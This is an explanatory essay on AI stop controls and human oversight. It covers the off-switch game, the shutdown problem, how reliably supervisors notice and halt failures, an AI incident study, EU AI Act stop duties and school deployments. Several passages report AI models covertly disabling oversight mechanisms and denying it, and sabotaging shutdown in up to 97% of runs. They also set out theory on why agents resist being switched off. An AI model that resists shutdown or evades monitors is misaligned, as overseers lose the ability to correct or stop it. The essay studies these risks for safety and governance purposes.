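In this game, the overseer's needless stops give the robot a reason to bypass her, but missed problems never do. Of the 11e lost to her mistakes, 9e comes from blocking good actions and only 2e from allowing bad ones. If she approves everything without looking, waiting is worth 7, the same as acting at once, so the robot loses nothing by asking her. If she instead stops it at random half the time, waiting is worth only 3.5.

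The tolerable error rate also falls as the robot becomes more confident. If it is 99% sure that the action is worth +10, acting at once is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so waiting is better only if e is below about 0.02. If it is completely sure, any chance of a needless stop makes waiting worse than acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch, because the car knows what it is supposed to do and she has poor judgement.

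"The Off-Switch Game" proves that if the human is perfectly rational, the robot does at least as well by waiting for her decision as by acting immediately or switching itself off. Waiting is strictly better if the robot is uncertain whether the action is good or bad, because it learns from her decision what she wants and loses nothing by waiting.

In practice, waiting for the information may lower the payoff. The game assumes it doesn't, but a delay that lowered the payoff by 1 would halve the tolerable error rate to about 9%, and one that lowered it by 2 or more would remove the incentive to wait.

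The robot's confidence also has to be justified. Suppose the action has a 90% chance of being good, but the robot puts it at 99%, and its overseer errs 5% of the time. The robot will act at once, because 5% is above its 2% limit. At the true 90%, acting is worth 7 and waiting is worth 8.45, so overconfidence leads the robot to bypass its overseer when her judgement would have helped.

More learning doesn't necessarily solve this. As a robot gathers evidence about what people want, it becomes less uncertain and has less reason to defer to them. The AI safety website Arbital calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Deferring less is harmless if the robot has reached the right conclusions, but a robot that started with wrong assumptions may stop deferring while it is still mistaken.

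Another objection is that real overseers don't err as the original paper assumes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled a person whose mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the original mathematical assumptions typically unrealistic, and works out what the robot will do for any belief and any pattern of human error. The overseer may also lack information, as in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024). Even a careful administrator may often make the wrong decision if she sees only a one-line summary of an email.

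The most practical objection is that suppliers don't generally build today's language models to the design the game describes. A buyer has no obvious way to check a claim that a model is suitably uncertain about its objectives, but can much more easily check whether a button cuts off the model's access to the mail account.

### The shutdown problem

The shutdown problem is the wider task of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise does its job competently. An early approach, by Soares and colleagues in 2015, adjusted the agent's objective so that it would accept being switched off. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this could at best make the agent indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

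In *The Shutdown Problem* (2025), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proves three theorems about why it is hard to design agents that shut down when told to. They suggest that agents meeting some conditions that seem harmless will often try to prevent their shutdown button from being pressed, or to cause it to be pressed, even to their own detriment.

Suppose an office agent can rank any two outcomes or treat them as exactly equal, and it is indifferent between shutting down now and finishing 100 letters. If it prefers finishing 101 letters to finishing 100, it must also prefer finishing 101 to shutting down, so it has a reason to keep anyone from pressing the shutdown button. If only 99 letters are available, it has a reason to get the button pressed. Because the agent is indifferent only at exactly 100 letters, a small change in its workload is enough to give it a reason to interfere with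 the button.

This also weakens the case for relying on uncertainty. In the off-switch game, the robot defers because it is unsure. If its uncertainty disappears, it could care whether the button is pressed, as the agent with the letters does. Thornley's theorems don't show that a safe design is impossible, because a designer can look for a condition to drop, such as the assumption that the agent can always rank two outcomes or treat them as exactly equal. The theorems also describe idealised agents with consistent preferences, and current language models often aren't that consistent.

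### From the classroom chatbot to the office agent

A conflict between a system's objective and a stop command matters very little for a classroom chatbot that takes no actions outside the chat. The model produces text only when the supplier's software runs it, so it cannot continue once the software stops doing so. If its training rewarded long conversations, it might write messages that make a pupil reluctant to leave, but it couldn't prevent a teacher from ending the session.

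An agent may also fail to stop for more ordinary reasons. A pupil who types "stop asking me questions" only adds text to the conversation, and the model may carry on, as LearnLM often did with pupils who had lost patience. A teacher's "end chat" button may also fail to reach the right process, for example if it closes the window on one device while the pupil stays logged in on another.

All three causes can affect an office agent. It can keep working after the administrator stops watching, and a long email thread can trigger compaction. If its task is to clear a backlog by five o'clock, stopping it at four counts as a failure.

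An agent's ability to get round a stop depends on its access. If it can send mail but can't change its own permissions, create new credentials or start programs on other machines, it has few ways to do so. A school's IT staff can usually restrict that access in an afternoon, even though the school can't inspect or rewrite the objective the model acquired in training.

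## Whether a person with a stop control will use it in time

A working stop control does nothing until someone uses it. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts. His shirt caught in the moving steps and tightened around his throat. According to Perez, surveillance video shows riders passing him for more than 20 minutes, with a marked emergency stop button beside them. Two pulled at him briefly and moved on, but no rider pressed the button. The escalator ran until a transit employee stopped it at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later.

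Few stops are easier to use than this one, because the danger was in plain view, the button needed no login, and anyone was allowed to press it. A teacher watching 30 chats on a dashboard has a much harder task.

### The argument in six premises

Johannes Walter, a researcher at the German economics institute ZEW, thinks too many people regard human oversight as a panacea and stop worrying about an AI system once a person is looking over it, as Andrews reports in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*. Spelled out, the belief that a person with a stop control makes a tool safe has six premises:

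1. The failure is visible to the supervisor.
2. She notices it in time.
3. She judges it correctly.
4. She has the authority to stop the tool and the will to do it.
5. The control works.
6. Stopping does less harm than continuing.

All six have to hold, so their probabilities multiply. Suppose each one holds with probability 0.9, given that the ones before it hold. The chance that all six hold is then

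0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53.

If the chance of noticing falls to 0.5 and the other five premises stay at 0.9, the supervisor's chance of preventing a failure is 0.5 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.30. These numbers are illustrative and don't describe any real tool, but they show how quickly small weaknesses compound. For the supervisor to prevent 90% of failures, each of the six premises would have to hold about 98% of the time.

The same multiplication shows which improvements help most. A stop button that never fails raises the total chance from 30% to only 33%, while raising the chance of noticing from 0.5 to 0.75 brings the total to 44%. Adding a second supervisor who also has a 30% chance would raise the total from 30% to about 51%, but only if the two fail independently. If both wait for the same alert and it never comes, the second supervisor adds nothing.

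### Whether the failure is visible

Many failures look like normal operation. When a marking system drops the second page of an essay, the examiner sees a plausible low mark. When an agent drifts off its task, each step can still look sensible. The evidence can also be false. Perez cites experiments in which AI models covertly disabled the mechanisms meant to oversee them and then denied it when asked.

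An organisation can detect some of these failures with the automatic page check and the outside logs described earlier. Software may also detect drift more easily than a person can. In one study that Perez cites, a simple monitor flagged about 95% of an agent's violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. But an agent can take four steps in a few seconds, so the warning is most useful if the monitor also pauses the agent.

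### Whether anyone notices in time

The most direct recent measurement of noticing comes from programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has traditionally asked its user to approve commands before it runs them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. (Approving it did no damage, because only the text on the screen had changed.)

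The testers caught the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. If the 13.6% rate replaced the combined probability of noticing and judging in the six-premise illustration, and the other four stayed at 0.9, the supervisor would prevent about 9% of failures.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result because it was arguing for replacing the requests with its own automatic check. The testers worked in a test environment with no project of their own to lose, which may have made them careless. The company doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous request appeared, so part of the decline might reflect the kind of person or task that generates many requests. Still, even if people protecting their own files caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would miss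 more than half.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most commands are safe, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of plans when the agent presents a whole plan for approval. People seem to look harder at a few decisions that matter to them than at a stream of small ones, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with as a matter of taste. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

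Figures that Anthropic released in February 2026 show how supervision changes with users' experience. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Blockchain News, citing the same figures, reports a share of more than 40% among users with 750 sessions. It also reports that experienced users interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for new users.

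Experienced users may have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in. This could be sensible, but the figures can't show that it is safer, because people interrupt an agent for many reasons, such as changing their minds. Once they have given up approvals, interrupting is also their only way to correct it mid-task. These users still let about 91% of turns run to the end.

Software can catch some of what a supervisor misses. In this test, Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the planted commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers blocked only six that the check let through, so using both would have raised the share blocked only slightly, to 89.6%.

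That result would not carry over to every failure. The planted commands were visibly dangerous, and a program can learn to recognise such commands. But the office agent's email with the wrong boy's support plan would look ordinary to anyone who didn't know the family.

### What the tutors did differently

The tutors in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* supervised the AI much more actively than Claude Code's users do. They changed 25.6% of the messages that LearnLM drafted, while Claude Code's users reject 3% of permission requests. The median change was 59 characters. About 8% of the changes affected only one or two characters, almost always to delete or replace an emoji, but even these suggest that the tutor had read the message.

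It probably helped that the trial's tutors were qualified teachers working in their own subject, and that they were responsible for every message and had instructions to revise each draft until they would be happy to send it themselves. A coding agent's user only has to decide whether to allow a command, and can easily do that without reading it.

The workload was also light. The 3,617 drafts averaged about 213 per tutor over seven weeks, or 30 a week, while some of Anthropic's testers had answered 50 requests before the dangerous one appeared. In a survey after the trial, 82.4% of the tutors said that LearnLM's most useful feature was letting them support several pupils at once. A school would want to save money by giving each tutor more pupils, but that would bring tutors' working conditions closer to those of the testers who approved almost everything.

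The trial's error count leaves out any mistake that a tutor let through. To measure how well tutors catch mistakes, researchers would have to slip known ones into the drafts, as Anthropic did with commands, and count how many reached the last check before the pupil.

### Whether the supervisor judges correctly

A supervisor who has noticed an output can still be too ready to believe it. This automation bias leads to two kinds of error, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls errors of commission and omission. An examiner who accepts a wrong mark because the system proposed it makes an error of commission. A safeguarding lead makes an error of omission by overlooking a worrying chat because the system raised no alert.

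The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they had a more favourable view of AI. A marking system that lets an examiner accept a mark with one click but requires a form to change it will therefore discourage some corrections.

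Older research on other kinds of automation found much the same. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 1999 study by Skitka and colleagues of people using an automated aid in flight tasks. Participants followed recommendations they wouldn't have made themselves, and cross-checked less when they had the aid. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), attributed the problem to limited attention and found that people skip their own checks especially when they have a lot to think about. A teacher in the middle of a lesson is in that position.

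However, automation bias may be weaker among experts doing their real jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they had no knowledge of or stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies without such evidence used experts on tasks that fitted their work. The survey suggests that much of the bias in earlier experiments came from people who had no reason to check properly. The tutors' behaviour in the LearnLM trial is consistent with this.

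Supervisors can also trust a tool too little. Judges in Kentucky adjusted their decisions to a new risk-scoring tool and then drifted back to their old habits, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. That was good if their habits were better than the tool, but a supervisor who overrides a sound system out of habit introduces mistakes.

Explaining an AI's answers does not reliably reduce over-reliance on it. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations increased over-reliance, and other research in which they reduced it because checking the AI's answer was easy compared with doing the task alone. A tutor's explanation of a fraction sum is quick to check, but an examiner checking an explanation of why an essay deserves four marks still has to read the essay.

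A better-supported method is to have people decide before they see the AI's answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which reports two studies of people judging AI output, found that it isn't easy to give judges useful help once they can see the output of a system they know is usually right. For the marking system, a senior examiner could mark a sample of scripts with the AI's marks hidden and then compare the two sets of marks. This takes as long as ordinary marking, so an exam board could do it only for a sample. It also doesn't suit the office agent, because if staff wrote every reply first, the agent would have nothing to do.

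### Whether she has the authority and the will

The two riders in Somerville who tried to help by pulling at McCluskey's clothes may not have thought of the stop button. They had the authority to press it, and their attempt shows that people there were not unusually callous. Perez cites a study of security-camera footage in which at least one bystander stepped in during nine out of ten public conflicts.

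Infobae's *Revelaron imágenes del trágico accidente donde un hombre murió atrapado* (2026) reports that the inspector on duty had started work at 4:45 and was busy with the list of tasks for opening the station. Accounts conflict on when someone called for help. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* says a passer-by called the emergency services roughly 18 minutes after the fall, while Infobae says nobody had contacted them when the employee stopped the escalator.

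After the death, the transit authority ran a campaign reminding riders to use the emergency buttons. The City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) reports that in June, passers-by pressed the stop button when another person's clothing caught in an escalator, and firefighters freed the person unhurt. In July, the same Davis escalator trapped a second rider, and a bystander pressed the button (Axios, 2026). Perez says they did so within about two minutes. These two incidents suggest that the public's failure to act in February wasn't inevitable. They can't show that the campaign worked, especially since news coverage of the death had also told people about the buttons.

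Trained professionals also hesitate to stop. When an aircraft comes in to land too fast, too high or otherwise out of position, the rules require the pilot to abandon the landing and go around. Pilots have the authority, training and controls to do this, yet only about 3% of these unstable approaches end in a go-around, according to a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation report that Perez cites. Presumably most of the others end in a normal landing, which would teach pilots that carrying on is fine. An examiner with a doubtful batch and a results day approaching is under similar pressure, and most of her doubtful batches will also turn out to be fine.

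If the threshold for halting is set in advance, as suggested earlier for the exam board, staff have less to decide in the moment. The go-around figure shows that a rule alone isn't enough, and aviation has responded by adding automatic warnings that pilots find hard to ignore.

### Whether the control works and stopping helps

One objection to the fifth premise is that AI models may resist being shut down. In more than 100,000 trials with 13 models, Schlatter and colleagues found that some sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs so that they could finish a task, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. Perez, who cites the study, points out that such tests are artificial and that the models often suspect a test. In a separate benchmark built from realistic, harmless scenarios, models resisted shutdown about 16% of the time.

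Neither figure is very relevant to a school that stops its office agent by blocking the mail account, because the agent has no part in that decision. The control is more likely to fail for an ordinary reason, such as an expired password or an administrator on leave.

The last premise fails when stopping causes harm, as an escalator's abrupt halt can. For ordinary halts, Washington's transit authority used a gentler "glide stop", which brought the steps to rest within 60 inches. The AI equivalents are the safe states described earlier. This premise also affects the fourth, because a supervisor who isn't sure what the button will do to 30 pupils' work has good reason to hesitate. A supplier can remove that reason by telling her exactly what stops and what the pupils will see.

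### Perez's study of AI incidents

Outside experiments, the broadest evidence on whether people stop harmful AI systems is Perez's study of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported AI harms and near harms. He took 1,480 incidents from 2003 to 2026 and used 80 to develop his questions. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then coded the other 1,400 without seeing each other's answers. Perez settled most disagreements using rules he had written beforehand, and decided those about agents or physical harm himself. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

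In 972 of these, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system. Withdrawing a product after the harm was complete didn't count as a stop. Of the 241 stops, only 32 came from a technical cut-off inside the system. The rest came from companies, regulators, courts and infrastructure providers.

The 972 incidents without a stop fall into two groups. In 340, somebody could have stopped the system and didn't. In the other 632, a stop would have been possible, but either the technology or the legal or institutional authority for it was missing. What was missing depended on the kind of harm:

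| Kind of harm | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

Of the 51 physical cases with a technical gap, 18 involved chatbots and similar systems, mostly in connection with self-harm or medical advice. A school might not expect a text-only tutor to be counted among these cases. For agents, the technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases, but 23 of those 30 involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents, so this is weak evidence about the office agent.

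Someone stopped the system in 241 incidents and could have but didn't in another 340, so people used a stop they had in roughly 41% of these cases. The true share is probably higher, because a stop that prevents harm seldom makes the news and so doesn't reach the database. The "could have stopped it" category also includes regulators with unused legal powers, not just operators with an unused switch.

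Coding by language models adds uncertainty. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of incidents, but on whether a stop had been feasible in only 60%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, and on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.46 and 0.32. Perez also rechecked 24 cases on which the models had agreed, chosen mainly because they were difficult, and changed five, which shows that both models can make the same mistake.

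The finding that most incidents went unstopped is fairly robust, since settling the disputed cases the other way would raise the unstopped share from 80% to about 86%. The split between missing authority and missing technology is less robust. Perez has no agreement figure for it, and his rules counted deepfakes and other fabricated content spread on platforms as cases of missing authority, which favours his argument that stopping AI is largely a legal problem. He acknowledges that reliable screening of such content isn't technically feasible, so another researcher could reasonably have counted many of these cases as missing technology.

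### What a human check can legitimise

If people often fail to notice, judge or act, a rule requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In 2022 Ben Green published a study of 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. As Perez summarises it, Green concludes that these policies legitimise the systems by requiring a check that people can't perform. An exam board, for example, might hesitate to buy a marking system that gives wrong marks to one essay in 50. The purchase is easier to defend if a senior examiner signs off every batch, even if she has time to read only a few scripts and the error rate barely changes.

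Others can also blame the person with the stop control when something goes wrong. The legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price use the term "liability sponge" for a human who absorbs responsibility for a system without really controlling it. They note that designers have an incentive to keep such a person in place even when she has no effective way to do the job.

Green's argument is strong against a policy that only names a supervisor, but weaker against supervision in general, because the LearnLM tutors improved what pupils received, under conditions a buyer can describe. A buyer can therefore ask for evidence that supervisors catch faults at the planned workload, and should treat the tool as unsupervised if there is none. For a marking system, that would mean judging whether its error rate would be acceptable if no examiner checked its marks.

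Crootof, Kaminski and Price also argue that policymakers should say what the human is for before requiring one. They warn that combining a person with a machine can "exacerbate the worst of each". The possible roles they list include correcting errors, keeping things going when the system fails, giving reasons for decisions, protecting the dignity of the people affected, and being accountable.

People in these roles need different things. An examiner who corrects errors needs time to re-mark scripts, whereas one who explains marks to pupils needs access to the essay and the mark scheme. A class teacher can't correct 30 simultaneous chats while teaching, but she can take over the lesson if the AI tutor has to stop, provided she has a worksheet ready. A school that simply calls her "the human in the loop" leaves her accountable for correcting the chats when she only has the means to take over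 the lesson.

### Training, workload, drills and protection

The usual answer is to train the supervisors. Andrews says they need AI literacy, training and authority, which is hard to dispute, but Walter warns that being an expert in a job doesn't necessarily make someone good at evaluating AI advice. Judges are highly trained in law, he says, but there is little research on what would help them judge an algorithm's recommendation. Training probably works best when it is specific to the tool. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests helping users form accurate expectations of how a system performs, and an hour spent on 20 real mistakes by the school's own AI tutor would do this better than a general course on AI.

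The evidence for limiting the workload is firmer, given how far detection fell among Anthropic's testers as requests accumulated. The software has to set the limit, because a busy administrator won't count her own approvals. If she needs 30 seconds to check an attachment properly and has 20 minutes a day for this, she can check 40. If the office agent proposes 60, the other 20 should wait for a colleague or until the next day. This makes the agent slower, and an organisation that can't accept the delay should give the agent fewer risky things to do.

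An organisation can measure its supervisors' attention with drills, by planting a harmless fault, as Anthropic did, and seeing whether anyone stops it. If staff catch 12 of 20 planted faults over a term, the best estimate is that they catch 60%, though with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. Drills should also help staff stay vigilant by making faults more frequent, because vigilance tends to decay when a monitored process rarely needs action. Staff should know that drills take place but not when. A planted message about suicide needs extra care, because a safeguarding lead looking for an invented pupil may miss a real pupil at risk.

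Staff also need protection when they stop a tool and turn out to be wrong. Suppose a needless halt to a lesson costs 1 unit of harm, and letting a real fault continue costs 20. If p is the chance that the fault is real, the teacher should stop the tutor when

20 × p > 1 × (1 − p), so p > 1/21, or about 5%.

If a missed fault does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, a teacher is right to stop the tool once the chance of a fault reaches 1 in 21. About 20 in 21 of the stops she makes at that point will be needless. If the head teacher asks her to justify each needless stop, she will soon start waiting until she is nearly certain of a fault, which is far too late.

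London's railway byelaws make it an offence to activate an emergency system "without reasonable cause", so a passenger who had a good reason to pull the alarm has done nothing wrong even if there was no danger. A school could likewise promise in writing not to penalise staff who had a good reason to stop an AI tool. If one teacher's stops keep turning out to be needless, the school should first check what the dashboard is showing her.

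## Who may stop a tool, who may restart it, and what the law requires

Anyone who promises not to penalise staff for stopping a tool is assuming that they were allowed to stop it. A person can have the ability, authority or duty to stop a tool without having the other two. A supply teacher without a login may have the authority to stop the AI tutor but not the ability. An IT technician with the master password could halt the marking system, though nobody has told him whether he is allowed to. A duty goes further than authority, because someone with a duty to stop a tool does wrong by leaving it running.

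When an organisation sets up accounts for a tool, it determines who is able to stop it. It has to decide separately who has the authority to do so, preferably in writing. The table shows one reasonable way to assign that authority in the three cases.

| | AI tutor | Marking system | Office agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil or member of the public | May end her own chat | May query a mark, but can't halt the marking | May report a wrong email to a person by phone |
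| Supervisor | Class teacher may stop it for the class | Senior examiner may block the release of marks and halt the batch | Administrator may limit it to drafts or have its mail account blocked |
| Safeguarding lead | May stop it for one pupil or the whole school | No role | May stop any message about a child at risk |
| IT administrator | Can stop it for the school, and does so when a supervisor asks | Can cut it off from the results database when the examiner asks | Can block the account and clear the queue, and may do so before asking anyone |
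| Head of the organisation | May suspend it, and decides on restart | May suspend it, and decides on restart | May suspend it, and decides on restart |
| Supplier | Can stop it for every customer | Can stop it for every customer | Can stop the agent, but not mail already in the queue |
| Regulator | Data protection authority may order the school to stop using pupils' data | Exams regulator may direct the exam board | Data protection authority may order the office to stop using personal data |

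The IT administrator can stop almost any tool but often knows least about what it is doing to pupils. A standing instruction can address this by requiring IT staff to stop a tool as soon as a named supervisor asks, and to discuss the reasons afterwards.

Regulators can order an AI tool stopped, but they usually depend on someone else to carry out the order. In Perez's incident study, government bodies ordered 58 of the 241 stops and courts ordered 41, while companies themselves decided on 76. Regulators also can't act until they hear about a problem, which is too late to stop a harmful chat.

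Only one person in each column decides whether to restart the tool. Many people should be able to stop a tool, because a needless stop usually does little harm, but each extra person who can restart it makes it more likely that a known fault will return.

### What the EU AI Act asks of each party

The AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to build in a way to stop them. The organisation deploying such a system must appoint people with the authority to stop it, and in some circumstances must suspend the system.

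Article 14 covers the design. The European Commission's *Article 14*, a page with the text as consolidated on 27 July 2026, lists what the supplier must enable supervisors to do:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse an output
- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state"

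The Act covers monitoring, overriding and stopping, but its wording is loose. Suppliers must provide these only "as appropriate and proportionate", and can either build a measure in or identify one for the deploying organisation to carry out. A supplier might therefore argue that telling an exam board to disconnect its results database is enough. The Act sets no time limit for halting a tool and, as Perez points out, doesn't define a safe state. But Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe the oversight measures, so a buyer can ask to read the instructions before signing.

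Article 12 of the Act requires automatic logs. Under Article 19, the supplier must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, and Article 26 sets the same minimum for the deploying organisation. If a marking system runs entirely on the supplier's servers, the exam board may control no logs and have to rely on the supplier's copy. Six months can also be too short, since a pupil who challenges an August result the following March might find that the record has gone.

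Article 26 also requires the deploying organisation to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A teacher who has to ask the head before stopping a high-risk tool arguably lacks that authority.

The organisation must also monitor the system according to the supplier's instructions. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act. The marking update that dropped second pages would probably meet this condition, because wrong marks can make pupils lose a place on a course.

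Perez calls this trigger self-judging because the organisation itself decides whether the risk is serious enough, using the supplier's instructions. The Act gives it no independent way to find a hidden fault. After a serious incident, it must tell the supplier first and the authority afterwards. Perez wants it to tell both at once, which seems right, since the supplier has the most to lose from a halt.

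A suspension also covers only the organisation's own use. If one exam board stops a faulty marking system, other boards can keep using it until the supplier or an authority acts. Authorities can order a supplier to correct, withdraw or recall a product, but the Act gives them no power over the stop button. The Act also doesn't require anyone to confirm that a system has stopped running.

### Which tools count as high-risk

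These duties apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, has four entries for education:

- deciding who gets into a school or course, or which one they go to
- evaluating learning outcomes, including to steer a pupil's learning
- assessing what level of education someone should receive
- monitoring pupils for cheating in tests

The European Commission explains that a system's classification depends on its intended purpose. A system sold to mark exams is high-risk because it evaluates learning outcomes. A general classroom chatbot often isn't, because its supplier doesn't intend it for any of the four high-risk uses. This holds even if pupils use it all day and one tells it about abuse at home, so the legal category is a poor guide to how much supervision the chatbot needs.

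The AI tutor is probably outside the list if it only explains fractions when asked, but probably inside if it scores pupils' answers and uses the scores to choose what they study next. The office agent is usually outside, unless someone uses it to rank applications for school places or to assess who qualifies for a public benefit. Some listed systems that do only a narrow or preparatory task are exempt. A program that only points out unusual patterns in human examiners' marking might qualify. Article 6 requires the Commission to publish guidelines and practical examples, which should matter most for borderline products like the tutor.

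A school can also make a tool high-risk by changing what it is used for. For example, a teacher might start using a general chatbot to mark exams that decide which set each pupil joins. Under Article 25, an organisation that changes a system's intended purpose in this way can take on the supplier's duties. Perez notes that the company still running the model then stops being the legal provider of that system, so the duty to provide a safe stop can move to a party less able to stop it. In this example, the school could have to provide a safe stop for a model it can't control.

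The Act bans some uses of AI even if staff can stop the tool at any time. For example, a school can't use a dashboard that infers boredom from pupils' faces, because the Act bans emotion recognition in education except for medical or safety reasons.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including education, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as some medical devices. The Commission had argued for more time because the technical standards were late. Until the duties apply, a school that wants what Article 14 requires has to get it another way, for example by copying the article's wording into its contract.

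### Stopping in other laws and standards

Perez surveyed forty AI laws, standards and company policies and found binding stop requirements in only seven: the AI Act, Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, two Korean framework acts, two sets of Chinese rules and California's AI Transparency Act.

The forty include 13 similar state laws on companion chatbots, which Perez counts separately, and several company policies and voluntary standards that were never meant to bind anyone. Counting the chatbot laws as one would make the figure seven out of 28. But his test for the seven is generous. California's law qualifies because it requires suppliers to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has disabled the label for AI-generated content, which has little to do with stopping a dangerous tool.

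Only three of the seven laws, the AI Act and those of Korea and Vietnam, target systems in operation. Under Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency can require developers, providers or users to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Under Vietnam's law, which Perez considers the most complete, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and government agencies can themselves require a suspension.

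None of the forty instruments fully sets out how several parties should coordinate a stop, what evidence they must preserve and when the system may run again. China's 2026 rules on human-like chatbots cover part of this by requiring a provider that limits or stops its service over a major security threat to store the records. No instrument specifies who may authorise a restart or what evidence they would need.

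Perez left out laws that aren't specifically about AI, so his survey misses some authority that schools and hospitals already have. A head teacher can take a program out of lessons without an AI law, and European data protection authorities can ban an organisation from processing personal data. These powers are general, so a supply teacher can't tell from them whether she may stop the AI tutor.

The US standards agency NIST comes closer in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. Under a provision called MANAGE 2.4, organizations should have mechanisms "in place and applied" to supersede, disengage or deactivate AI systems that don't perform as intended, with responsibilities assigned and understood. Unlike Article 14, this provision covers an ordinary classroom chatbot, and an American school district could adopt it as policy today. But nobody enforces it, and it doesn't set out how to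 restart a system.

American AI law does little to help school staff stop a tool. Perez found no AI-specific American law that gives anyone the power to halt a running system. Twelve states have passed companion-chatbot laws, which require operators to tell users that they are talking to a machine and to refer anyone who expresses suicidal thoughts to crisis services. None of these laws requires the operator to end the conversation. Ohio now requires every school district to have an AI policy, but Jiang describes the requirement as covering when teachers and pupils may appropriately use AI, not who may stop it.

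California's PAUSE Act, which legislators did not enact, would have gone further. If a user expressed a credible crisis twice within 72 hours, the chatbot would have had to stop replying until a human moderator had reviewed the exchange and decided what to do. The operator could not have described the pause as a punishment. The bill is unusual in setting a condition for restarting, and the pause resembles the safe state suggested earlier for a pupil who tells the tutor she wants to hurt herself. But the moderator would have worked for the operator, so a school's safeguarding lead would have had no part in the decision.

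### Gemini in Google Classroom

Districts kept control of pupils' access when Google opened Gemini in Classroom to pupils of all ages in August 2026, a change it had announced in June. Jiang reports that Gemini stayed off where a district had switched it off for pupils.

Districts that already allowed pupils some use of Gemini had agreed to a narrower use. Until August, Google had allowed the Classroom feature only for students aged 18 or over. Now a district that did nothing would have a chatbot in the platform its younger pupils used for schoolwork. Justin Reich, who studies education technology at MIT, said staff normally have time to weigh up a new feature first, but this time districts had to decide almost immediately. Michael Martin, the principal of Plymouth High School in Ohio, learned about the change from a news story.

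Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, which reviews children's technology, said the Gemini rollout "defaults to adoption rather than permission". If an administrator misses an announcement, Gemini stays on. Microsoft's Copilot, by contrast, is off by default for school pupils, and an administrator has to turn it on for those aged 13 and over.

Martin kept Gemini off because teachers lacked training. This implies that a school could turn Gemini on once its teachers are trained, although the school would still have to decide how much training is enough and who confirms it. In January, Common Sense Media had also reported problems with the tool itself. It said Gemini often gave a kindergartner and a high school senior much the same answer to similar prompts about subjects such as emotional support, and tended to miss warning signs of conditions like psychosis.

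### The restrictions in New York and Los Angeles

On 2 September, New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, and schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI that pupils use directly. The moratorium covers preschool to eighth grade (about age 14) and affects nearly 600,000 pupils (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First*, 2026). Some groups are exempt, including pupils with disabilities who use assistive technology. Up to 50,000 high school pupils can use five approved tools under a trained teacher's direct supervision.

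The mayor mainly cited a lack of evidence. In the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference* (2026), he said he had yet to see a study showing benefits for elementary and middle school pupils, apart from research sponsored by companies that stand to profit. The LearnLM trial wouldn't satisfy him, because Google and Eedi ran it. A city is entitled to require suppliers to prove that their tools benefit pupils, but that standard differs from the evidence of harm that would justify stopping a tool in the middle of a lesson.

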